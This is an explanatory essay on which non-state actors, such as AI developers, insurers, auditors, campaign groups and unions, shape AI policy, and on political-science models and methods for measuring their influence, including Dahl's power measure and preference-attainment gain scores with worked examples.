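# Which non-state actors shape AI policy, and how their influence is measured

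## Who the actors are and what influence means

Non-state actors are people and organisations outside government, such as companies, insurers, auditors, campaign groups, unions and universities. In AI policy they press governments over laws and agency rules. They also write many rules themselves, in technical standards, contracts, insurance policies and the terms on which companies release models. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the political theorists Erman and Furendal, defines global AI governance to include private rules, such as a company's internal ethics guidelines, as well as declarations and laws.

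There are two kinds of rules. Deployment policy governs who may use an AI system and for what, such as whether a bank may let a model reject loan applications or a school may give its pupils a chatbot. Safety policy governs the system itself, through testing, disclosure and limits on release.

Companies that agree on the need for safety policy still disagree sharply about its content. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models (the most capable ones) and block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI would build up the federal government's existing testing centre, but does not say whether the centre could halt a release.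 Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that a delay of even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead.

Deployment and safety policy overlap in practice. If a developer or a government shuts down a model after an incident, the shutdown is a safety measure, but it also creates a deployment problem for any company that has built the model into a critical system.

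### The actors and their venues

A venue is a place where someone makes or applies rules. The main venues in AI policy are legislatures, executive offices such as the White House or the European Commission, regulatory agencies, standards committees, courts and contract negotiations. Elections also count because they determine who serves in several of the others.

Some classifications of the actors are much more detailed than others. *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella, 2025) maps 15 kinds of stakeholder, including state bodies. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing how well AI models predict the effects of policies, uses 34 roles. Nine groups cover most of the non-state actors.

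| Actor | What it wants | What it can offer or withhold | Main venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (train AI models) | Freedom to release; rules that bind rivals too | Technical knowledge, early access to models, investment; the model itself | Legislatures and executive offices |
| Deployers (use AI in their own business) | Reliable models, news of incidents, no sudden shutdowns | Revenue, experience of AI in daily use; adoption | Contracts with developers |
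| Cloud and chip suppliers | Open markets, steady demand for computing | Computing power, knowledge of who buys it | Agencies that control exports; supply contracts |
| Insurers | Losses they can predict and cap | Cover, at a price and on conditions | Insurance contracts |
| Auditors and standards bodies | Laws and customers that require their work | Certificates, adverse findings, technical wording | Standards committees; audit contracts |
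| Campaign groups | Protection from harm; often tighter safety rules | Votes, publicity, moral standing, lawsuits | Elections, legislatures, courts |
| Unions | Job security, a say over AI at work | Labour, members' votes | Collective bargaining |
| Universities and think tanks | Policy that draws on their research | Evidence, ready-made proposals | Agency consultations, expert panels |
| Funders (foundations, investors) | A mission, or a return | Money and the conditions attached to it | Grant agreements, boardrooms |

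Erman and Furendal sort the authority of such actors into epistemic (others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge), market and moral. Developers are the only actors in the table with both epistemic and market authority. Their motives are harder to determine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many developers' safety views are genuine, but also that the firms are commercially vulnerable to cheap models whose weights anyone can download. A rule that slowed those rivals would address the developers' safety concerns and also protect their business. Developers also differ in how well they can handle regulation. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sketches a typology in which large firms have the staff to comply with rules and to influence regulators, start-ups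 are strained by compliance costs, and open-source communities have almost no formal capacity to comply.

Market authority often takes the form of refusal, most clearly among insurers. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. Insurers have also been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 US states by mid-2026. Insurers made these decisions without a vote by any legislature. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up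 the AI insurance market. Allen writes for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, so the paper is also an example of the proposals think tanks offer.

How much influence audit firms have on AI policy depends heavily on whose proposal becomes law. OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, as Pielemeier and colleagues report, and Anthropic would assign auditors at random so that a company could not pick its own. Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process. Meta does not mention external audits.

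Campaign groups and unions have less money, so they have to find something else that decision-makers care about. In October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Unions can withhold labour, though how much influence this gives them depends on the law. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) points out that American companies face mild penalties for breaking the rules that protect workers who organise. Many campaign and research groups also depend on grants, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls on governments, foundations and companies to make that funding sustained and independent.

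The table has no row for ordinary users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Large, scattered groups also find it harder to organise than small ones with a lot at stake, so the public mostly influences policy through elections, or through campaign groups and unions that speak for part of it.

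### Why regulators belong in the account

Regulators are state bodies. Casovan and Sentinella describe them as unelected governmental bodies that implement and enforce what legislators pass, and place standards bodies outside national government. But an account of outside influence that omitted regulators, or treated them as passive targets of lobbying, would be inaccurate, because officials have their own aims and choose whom they deal with.

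Officials do need outside help with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, and warns that the expertise firms offer is mixed with self-interest. Relying on it can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation in its own favour. But Dür and De Bièvre (2008) observe in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that when several groups can supply the same thing, politicians can play them off against one another and concede nothing. Some groups also depend on state money to survive, which gives officials power over them.

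Officials can also refuse what companies propose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was dismissive, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Later that month the White House invited technology executives of its choosing to a lunch and had them sign a voluntary safety pact whose terms it had set. The pact is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and asks advanced labs to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress.

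### Access, activity, success and influence

People who write about lobbying often confuse access, activity, success and influence. Access is contact with decision-makers. Activity is whatever an actor does to get what it wants. Le and colleagues code it with fifteen verbs, including lobby, litigate, fund and audit. Success means the outcome matches what the actor wanted, and influence means the actor affected the outcome.

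Access is the easiest of the four to see, and some very rich companies lack it. Seven of them, including JPMorgan Chase, General Motors and Pfizer, launched America's AI Deployer Council in November 2026, arguing that the policy conversation had left corporate America out. Mills (2026) wrote in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* that Washington had until then mainly offered seats to frontier AI and technology companies. One of the council's complaints is that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models.

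Participation alone proves little about influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists eighteen companies and about thirty civil society bodies as reviewers, which is good evidence that they had a chance to comment but doesn't show that their comments changed anything.

How much a group lobbies is an equally poor guide to its influence. Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that groups sometimes lobby to attract new members or keep existing ones happy. A group that has already got its way also has no reason to lobby. Dür gives the example of the EU's farm policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform.

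Dür takes a definition of influence from the political scientist Jack Nagel, who in 1975 described it as a causal relation between what an actor prefers and what happens. Because the relation is causal, identifying influence means considering what the outcome would have been if the actor had wanted something else.

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an essay from 1957, had already put a similar idea into numbers. One actor has power over another to the extent that it gets the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. Dahl measures the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

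$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the second actor responds if the first one acts, and $p_2$ is the probability that it responds the same way if the first one does nothing. In Dahl's illustration, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for an increase on television and 0.1 if the President does not, so $M = 0.3$. An $M$ of zero means no power, and an $M$ of one means the response always follows the act and never happens without it. $M$ can be negative, as with a son who goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn.

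Suppose that a trade association of AI companies writes to a state legislature against a testing bill. The sponsor has already lost the votes, and the bill has a 95% chance of failing. When it fails, the association gets the result it wanted and may well tell its members that it killed the bill. But the letter didn't change the bill's chance of failing, so $M = 0.95 - 0.95 = 0$. Dahl's own example is a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they would anyway.

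A group can also have power without success, as when a union's campaign cuts a bill's chance of passing from 80% to 60% but the bill passes anyway. Dür similarly points out that when groups lobby against each other, one may look beaten even though it prevented something worse.

The philosopher Brian Barry, whose argument Lukes and Haglund set out, distinguishes "luck" from "decisiveness". Luck is the chance that you get the outcome you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying would add to that chance. In Dahl's notation, luck is $p_2$ and decisiveness is $M$. The trade association succeeded entirely through luck.

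Lukes and Haglund reply that a single match between a group's interests and a policy outcome may be luck, but when the two match year after year, something keeps producing the match, and past political choices are usually part of it. They think the political scientist Keith Dowding's description of capitalists as "systematically lucky" obscures the power it should explain. Their objection seems right, and it leads to the idea of structural power, which is the influence a company has because a government depends on its investment or products. But structural power does not support the trade association's claim about its letter, since a company may benefit a good deal from its position even if a particular campaign had no effect.

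Meta's position in late 2026 shows how hard it is to sort a real case. The company opposes review before release, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was at the White House on the day of the September event, and the pact is voluntary. Meta therefore had access and something close to success. But President Trump had repealed a Biden-era order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and his administration had since cancelled developers' duty to share safety test results with the government. $p_2$ was therefore already high, so the pact is weak evidence that Meta influenced anything that month. Amodei was also at the White House that day, but Anthropic did not get the agency it wanted.

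Nagel's definition of influence is broader than Dahl's. Dahl compares the response when an actor acts with the response when it doesn't, and the act must come before the response. Nagel requires only a preference. If a commissioner drops a proposal because farmers would hate it, Nagel's definition counts this as influence even though the farmers have done nothing. Dahl's formula can't measure it because there is no act to compare. Officials can guess the objections of large AI developers in advance, so Nagel's definition suits AI policy better. Dahl's formula is still the clearest way to express how much influence an actor had.

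### Where influence can act

An actor can work on who decides, on what reaches the agenda, or on what is decided.

The first covers elections and appointments. Dür's example is groups that try to affect the choice of rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the European Parliament. Guardrails Action's letter to candidates belongs here. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz belongs here in a different way, because its head advises President Trump on science and technology.

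Power over the agenda is easier to miss, because it may leave nothing to observe. In the 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called it the second face of power, since people who keep an issue from coming up don't have to defeat it. Dür imagines a researcher who sees an EU directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective. The groups may have shaped the text before the Commission proposed it. Erman and Furendal make the same complaint about AI, where debate over the merits of particular proposals tends to overlook who put them on the agenda. Individuals can set the agenda too. According to the Los Angeles Times, existential risk moved to the centre of debate in September 2026 when a little-known Anthropic engineer quit and called for a pause, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took up the call afterwards.

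Policy decisions include the details of a policy and continue after its announcement. Dür and De Bièvre treat the official position and its implementation as separate outcomes, each of which an actor may win or lose. Le and colleagues note that after the United States barred exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, chipmakers lobbied to adjust the rule's thresholds. The White House pact leaves much more than thresholds open. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". The administration has given no details on how to carry it out, so the companies that signed will largely decide for themselves what it requires.

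## How political scientists explain the influence of outside groups

Political scientists use several models to explain why some outside groups affect policy more than others. Many AI laws fit more than one of these, so choosing between models requires knowing what evidence would count against each.

### Collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins a good law, people who did nothing to help benefit too, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake suffer least from this problem.

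Suppose a testing rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million chatbot users and would cost four developers $100 million each. No user would pay for a $1 million campaign to gain $10, but any one of the developers would be willing to fund the whole campaign against the rule, even if the other three paid nothing. The rule would therefore have no organised supporters, even though its total benefit of $1 billion exceeds its $400 million cost.

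For AI, then, a few developers should organise more effectively than millions of users and workers. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Businesses that use AI fall between these two groups. They are rich but numerous, and few have as much at stake in AI rules as a developer does. This may be why America's AI Deployer Council did not appear until November 2026.

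Olson's theory is better at explaining which groups organise than which groups win. For *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) interviewed European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. They counted 1,043 outside participants (some groups more than once), of which 651 came from business, much as Olson would expect. But compared with having no new law, 65% of citizen groups gained from the final outcome and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors gained and 44% lost.

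The figures don't refute Olson, because they leave out groups that never managed to organise. They also start from the Commission's proposal, so they miss any proposal that business had already kept off the agenda. Evidence that AI users organise as readily as developers do, without a union or foundation paying for it, would be a better case against Olson.

### Exchange

Exchange models treat lobbying as a trade. Dür and De Bièvre write that officials may need campaign money, expertise, and information about voters or about what other policymakers think. Groups supply these things in return for access or influence, and they do best when nobody else can supply the same things.

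Political institutions affect what officials need. Members of the US House of Representatives need money and support for re-election. The European Commission faces no voters and has a small staff for its workload, so it needs information and legitimacy. An AI company should therefore gain more from donations in Washington than in Brussels, where sharing its engineers' knowledge should help more. Campaign groups can also help the Commission by making a proposal look legitimate. On technical questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, developers should do well in both places.

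Lobbyists' behaviour fits this model badly. In a 2006 article, Hall and Deardorff point to a classic 1963 study of American trade policy, which found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them. That would be a waste of money if the purpose of lobbying were to buy support. Hall and Deardorff argue instead that lobbying works as a subsidy. The lobbyist does research and drafting for an ally whose staff are short of time, and the ally gets more done. On this account, an AI developer that drafts amendments for a friendly senator could affect the law without changing anyone's mind.

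The value of expertise is also uncertain. Commission officials in Dür and colleagues' study rated the technical knowledge of the typical business group and the typical citizen group the same ("high"), yet the citizen groups did much better. AI may be different, because developers can study their own models before anyone else sees them. If governments hire enough testers of their own and developers keep just as much influence, then developers weren't getting that influence in exchange for expertise.

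### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business holds a privileged position even when it doesn't lobby. Private firms make most of the big investment decisions in a capitalist economy. A government that drives investment away loses jobs and growth, so officials have a reason to accommodate business.

AI companies have an unusual amount of this power in the United States. According to *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, a 2026 feature from the National University of Singapore, AI-related capital spending drove roughly half of inflation-adjusted US growth in the first half of 2025. The government also depends on technology companies as a customer. *Infrastructural Capture*, by the Austrian institute oiip, describes how firms that supply the federal government's digital infrastructure and computing capacity gain leverage over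 later contracts and policies. Lindblom's argument implies that the governments most dependent on AI companies will regulate them most gently, regardless of how much the companies lobby.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper stresses in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that the dependence can run both ways. Ireland relies on investment from Silicon Valley firms, and the firms rely on Irish tax policy and on Ireland to defend their interests in EU negotiations. Structural power also differs from firm to firm. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government courted German carmakers while taxing foreign banks heavily, because it needed the carmakers for its growth plan. An AI developer should therefore have more structural power where it builds data centres than where it only sells subscriptions. Araz Taeihagh, the policy scholar whom NUS interviewed, would qualify this, since developing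 countries may find it very hard to do without the firms' services.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected in 1995 that American firms had faced rising taxes and closer regulatory supervision for years, which is hard to explain if governments always defer to investors. A weaker version of the theory survives this objection but is hard to test, because an official who quietly drops a proposal leaves no trace. Public quarrels between companies and governments provide little evidence either way. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the relationship as both close and conflictual. Comparing countries would provide the most useful evidence. If countries with a large AI industry adopt rules as strict as those in countries with none, and their voters want similar things, then structural power matters less than Lindblom thought.

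### Quiet politics

The main finding of Culpepper's *Quiet politics and business power* (2011) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Takeovers lead to layoffs, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so political parties mostly stayed out. Corporate managers got to write the rules because they had lobbying capacity and legislators deferred to them. Culpepper thinks these two advantages matter more than campaign donations.

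Informal committees are a typical setting for quiet politics. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, recounts Culpepper's example of Britain's Cadbury Committee, which developed "best practices" in corporate governance and gave senior managers great power over the rules for their own conduct. In AI policy, companies should likewise have the most influence in standards committees and in disputes over the computing threshold at which a law applies, and less influence on issues that anger voters.

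*In the metaverse, politicians can hear you scream* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read news coverage of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. In all four countries, the coverage raised support for technology regulation and made people care more about the issue, and anger explained part of the effect. The experiment shows that scandals can make an issue salient, but it does not show that companies then lose policy fights.

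The EU study measures outcomes more directly. Dür and colleagues scored each group from -100 to 100, with positive scores for groups that gained. Business averaged 9.6 on issues with little conflict among lobby groups and -8.7 where conflict was high, while citizen groups' average rose from 15.8 to 28.1. The pattern fits Culpepper's argument, though conflict among lobbyists isn't the same as public attention.

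Business can also win high-salience fights. Swiss voters rejected an inheritance tax after business associations, which were united against it, argued that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. But business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. So salience probably hurts an industry most when the industry is divided or can't find a sympathetic victim. Culpepper also worries that salience works only if people see the same news, and fewer of them do. Groups also raise an issue's salience on purpose, as Dür and De Bièvre note, so attention may partly result from the contest. The model would fail if AI companies won as often on front-page issues as on obscure ones.

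### Capture

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his theory, the industry has the most at stake, so its firms organise, and officials sell them protection that only the state can provide, usually rules that keep out competitors. It implies that the largest AI developers will support licences and tests that small rivals can't afford.

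Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, by working out who gains and who loses. But another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They define capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

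1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A match between a rule and an industry's wishes does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Carpenter and Moss discuss American limits on workplace cotton dust, which large firms stopped asking to change once they had paid to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now liked the rule because its cost deterred newcomers. But their silence could equally reflect inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of changing any policy in the American system. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, adds that the industry's interest and the public's may simply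 coincide. The same ambiguity arises when a frontier developer supports a testing law it already complies with.

The first condition is especially hard to meet for AI. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts named 14 goals for regulation. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the intent of statutes can serve as the benchmark, which works when an agency departs from its mandate but not when the industry succeeds by preventing a statute. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, the reverse of Stigler's prediction, though most did not think capture had already happened. The interviews date from early 2024, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has since mapped a much larger range of industry interference.

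The strength of capture also matters for policy. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if regulation still does more good than no regulation would, and strong if the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or completely replaced. Dickinson treats the danger of capture as a reason to pass few laws aimed at particular technologies. This argument holds only if the capture would be strong, and Carpenter and Moss think weak capture is much more common.

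Their test may miss real cases because intent is hard to prove, a drawback they accept. It also excludes structural power. If a government softens an AI bill for fear of losing investment and the industry has done nothing, the industry has influenced the bill but has not captured anyone. Evidence that the industry fought the rule and lost, or got what it wanted without acting, therefore counts fairly clearly against a claim of capture.

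### Counteractive lobbying

Groups also lobby to counteract their rivals' lobbying. David Austen-Smith and John Wright developed this idea in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) and *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996). It gives another reason why groups lobby legislators who already agree with them: they want to stop the other side from winning those legislators over.

Suppose an AI safety bill has a 40% chance of passing if nobody lobbies. Campaigners acting alone would raise this to 65%, and developers acting alone would cut it to 15%. If both lobby, the chance returns to 40%. A researcher who compares this bill with similar ones that nobody lobbied on will see no difference and may conclude that lobbying is pointless. But each side changed the bill's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, given what the other was doing. Even if the bill passes and the developers lose,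 they still influenced its chances.

Dür and De Bièvre expect lobbies to oppose each other mostly on regulatory policies, because these often impose concentrated costs on one side and give concentrated benefits to the other. Rules on AI testing fit that description better than research grants do. Industry lobbying on such rules should rise and fall with campaigners' activity. If a company lobbies its allies just as hard when it has no opponents, Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory is a better explanation.

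The model is easy to abuse because any losing lobbyist can claim that the outcome would have been worse without their work. This claim is credible only if there is independent evidence of the alternative, such as a stricter draft that had enough votes to pass before the lobbying began.

### Policy streams and large technology companies

The political scientist John Kingdon's multiple streams framework explains when governments take up an issue. It distinguishes three streams: problems that people notice, policies that experts consider workable, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. *Value Change, Value Conflict, and Policy Innovation* explains that Kingdon took the streams to be largely independent. An issue gets onto the agenda when someone Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur joins the streams, usually during a short window when the government is ready to act.

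Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that large technology companies now work in all three streams: problems, policies and politics. The companies affect which problems people notice by funding research, hiring leading academics and running the platforms that carry the news. They affect which policies look workable by selling governments digital tools that make some options cheaper than others. In politics, they pay lobbyists and finance political actors, and staff move between the companies and government. Khanal and colleagues add a fourth stream, technology, which the companies largely control, and conclude that the streams are no longer independent and that this concentrates power in private companies.

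Kingdon's framework treats a dramatic event as an opening for anybody with a proposal. Khanal and colleagues instead treat the launch of ChatGPT as an event that sped up the concentration of power in technology companies' hands. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines public discussion of the same launch, argues that such events let people voice concerns and find others who share them. This may make it easier for them to mobilise politically against the industry or anyone else.

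Much of the evidence for the companies' reach concerns lobbying budgets, research funding and contacts with government, which show access and activity rather than influence. In their more careful follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal and colleagues treat the all-powerful entrepreneur as an ideal type that the companies approximate, and accept that institutions and politics limit what the companies achieve. Taeihagh told NUS that public backlash can still block them. The strong version of the argument would be wrong if opportunities to pass AI legislation regularly produced laws that the largest companies had opposed.

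### Does rising public concern about AI weaken industry influence?

The models lead to conflicting answers to this question. Each model's predictions below assume that more people worry about AI but nothing else changes at first.

| Model | Prediction | Reason | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Hardly, until concern produces organisations | Worried people still leave the campaigning to others | Rules tighten where no organised group pressed for them |
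| Exchange | Yes on issues that move votes; less on technical detail | Votes become worth more to politicians, but officials still need expertise | Companies keep their influence on vote-moving issues, or lose it on technical ones first |
| Structural power | No, as long as growth depends on AI investment | Officials fear a slump more than they fear angry voters | The most dependent governments tighten rules as fast as the others |
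| Quiet politics | Yes, on the issues that the public follows | Politicians stop deferring to business when voters are watching | Companies win as often on front-page issues as on obscure ones |
| Capture (Stigler) | No; it may even help the largest companies | Incumbents turn a demand for rules into rules that burden rivals | New rules cost the largest developers more than their smaller competitors |
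| Counteractive lobbying | Visible wins may fall while influence does not | Companies lobby harder to cancel the campaigners' gains | Industry lobbying stays flat as campaigners become more active |
| Policy streams (Khanal and colleagues) | Not necessarily | Concern opens a window, and large companies have proposals ready for it | Windows produce laws that the largest companies opposed |

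## Three ways to measure influence on a decision

Testing any of these models requires a way to measure influence. Dür groups existing attempts into three methods. Process tracing reconstructs the steps from a group's action to a decision. Attributed influence relies on the judgement of people who know the field. Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. Researchers can reach quite different conclusions about the same case depending on which method they use.

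To compare the three methods, suppose a government wants outside testers to examine frontier models before release. Each version of the rule is scored for strictness from 0 (no duty to test) to 100 (testers examine every model and can block its release). The government proposes a rule at 80, and the legislature passes one at 50. AI developers would most like a rule at 20, a campaign group wants 100, and an insurer that covers AI companies wants 60 because it needs test results to set its prices. Political scientists call these preferred outcomes the groups' ideal points. The reversion point, which is the outcome if the legislature passes nothing, is 0.

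### Process tracing

When Dür reviewed the field in 2008, most studies of lobbying in the EU used process tracing. In this method, the researcher uses documents, press reports and interviews to establish what a group wanted, what it did to get it, whom it reached, how decision-makers responded, how well the decision matched the group's wishes and whether the group was satisfied afterwards.

For the testing rule, a researcher would look for the developers' letters, the minutes of their meetings with ministers and the successive drafts. If a draft written a week after a meeting cut the number from 80 to 50 and used the developers' own wording, that would be strong evidence of their influence. The researcher would still have to rule out other explanations, such as the government discovering a shortage of qualified testers.

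Published studies often have to rely on less evidence. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the role that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, played in the Single European Act, the treaty that helped relaunch European integration in the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign. This evidence makes a good case that the Round Table mattered, but all three facts could also be true if governments had already wanted the treaty and welcomed business support for it.

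Process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Suppose the developers caused the change through four steps, and each step independently had a 0.8 probability of leaving evidence. Evidence of all four steps would survive in only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of such cases, so a researcher who insists on evidence for every step would miss the influence in the other 59%. Closed-door lobbying makes the problem worse because the meeting itself is often the step that lacks evidence.

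Interviews fill some of the gaps but introduce errors. Lobbyists tend to claim influence, and officials tend to deny it. People also forget, and they arrange past events into a story. In EU studies, the easiest people to interview are often Commission officials, who may have a stake in one version of events. A researcher who believes the lobbyists can overestimate influence, so the method tends to underestimate it only when applied strictly.

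Researchers also disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that fought an EU fund to compensate victims of oil pollution. The fund was never created, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. This seems right for AI too, because the computing threshold in an AI law is a technical question, but it determines which companies the law covers.

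Finally, process tracing takes so much work that a researcher can study only a few cases, and researchers tend to pick well-known disputes. If Culpepper is right that business does best on issues the public ignores, even a large collection of such studies will understate the influence of business.

### Attributed influence

The second method is to ask people to rate a group's influence, usually on a numerical scale. The respondents may be the group itself, its peers, or experts who observe it. The political scientist James March described this approach in 1955 and called the result attributed influence.

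A survey is much cheaper than process tracing. It can also cover every route to influence at once, since a respondent who says that AI developers are powerful may be thinking of their lobbying, their donations or the government's dependence on their investment. But a survey measures perceptions, and respondents have reasons to distort their answers. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that its opponents don't organise. Peers may exaggerate a rival's influence to provoke a backlash. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations.

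Self-ratings can be wrong even when lobbyists answer sincerely. Amy McKay of the University of Exeter and colleagues used interviews with 776 American lobbyists from a 1993 study. They compared the lobbyists' accounts of their own success with legislative outcomes and with the accounts of others on the same side. Well-paid lobbyists based in Washington tended to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs. The researchers found no observable association between a lobbyist's income and success.

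Officials' ratings have a different bias. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential* examines 103 prominent groups and 28 EU legislative proposals that passed in 2015 and 2016. The ratings depended partly on what a group could contribute to policy and partly on whether officials saw it as an insider. They may still be accurate, since insiders often do have more influence, but officials may also be confusing familiarity with influence.

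Experts who rate groups across many issues tend to remember the prominent ones. They may also repeat what they have read in academic studies, or common beliefs such as that big companies are powerful. Attributed influence can therefore be too high or too low, but it favours high-profile groups. In the testing case, most respondents would name the developers and the campaign group, and few would think of the insurer. A general question about influence over AI policy would also hide differences between issues. For example, a union might matter a great deal for rules on workplace monitoring and hardly at all for model testing.

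### Preference attainment

Preference attainment now dominates research on lobbying. Vannoni (2016) complains in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that this happened without enough discussion of what the method can and cannot show.

One way to measure influence is to record whether each group got what it wanted. Christine Mahoney did this for 26 EU issues, and Dür did it for 19 aspects of the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks. A more precise version places the groups and the outcome on a scale and measures the distances between them. Researchers need only the groups' preferences and the outcome, so they can cover many cases. They can also detect influence that left no trace in the record, because a secret meeting or a threat to move investment should still affect the outcome.

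Dür and colleagues got the positions on the scale from interviews with Commission officials, who put the two groups that were furthest apart at 0 and 100, then placed the other groups, the final law and the reversion point. On an EU rule about tyre noise, for example, tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tighter limit and were at 0, while environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger cars and were at 100. The law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official interviewed placed it three quarters of the way towards the environmental groups. To check the officials' accounts, coders sorted 251 positions from the groups' own submissions into three bands. The two sources agreed closely, with a score of 0.87 where 1 means perfect agreement.

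Distance alone is a poor measure of success, because it ignores where policy started. Researchers therefore often calculate a gain:

$$G = |x - B| - |x - O|$$

Here $x$ is the group's ideal point, $O$ is the outcome and $B$ is a baseline. The gain is positive if the outcome is closer to $x$ than the baseline is. Dür and colleagues use the reversion point as $B$. For the developers in the testing case, this gives a gain of $|20-0| - |20-50| = 20 - 30 = -10$. If $B$ is the government's proposal instead, the gain is $|20-80| - |20-50| = 60 - 30 = +30$.

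| Group | Ideal point | Distance to the final rule | Gain over the reversion point (0) | Gain over the proposal (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20 | 30 | -10 | +30 |
| Campaign group | 100 | 50 | +50 | -30 |
| Insurer | 60 | 10 | +50 | +10 |

### The baseline decides who won

The three measures in this table give different results. By distance to the final rule, the insurer did best and the campaign group did worst. Compared with having no law, the campaign group and the insurer gained equally and the developers lost. Compared with the proposal, the developers were the clear winners and the campaign group lost.

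Dür and colleagues defend the reversion point with an example. One actor has an ideal point of 20, another has 50, and the outcome is 35. Both are 15 points from the outcome, so measured by distance alone they did equally well. But if the reversion point is 20, the first actor already had what it wanted and lost 15 points, while the second gained 15.

The baseline matters just as much in real data. In their study, the average gain over the reversion point was -1.82 for business groups and 25.16 for citizen groups. A researcher who measured only distance would have reported that business did better, because the typical business group's ideal point of 27 was closer to the typical outcome of 50 than the typical citizen group's was.

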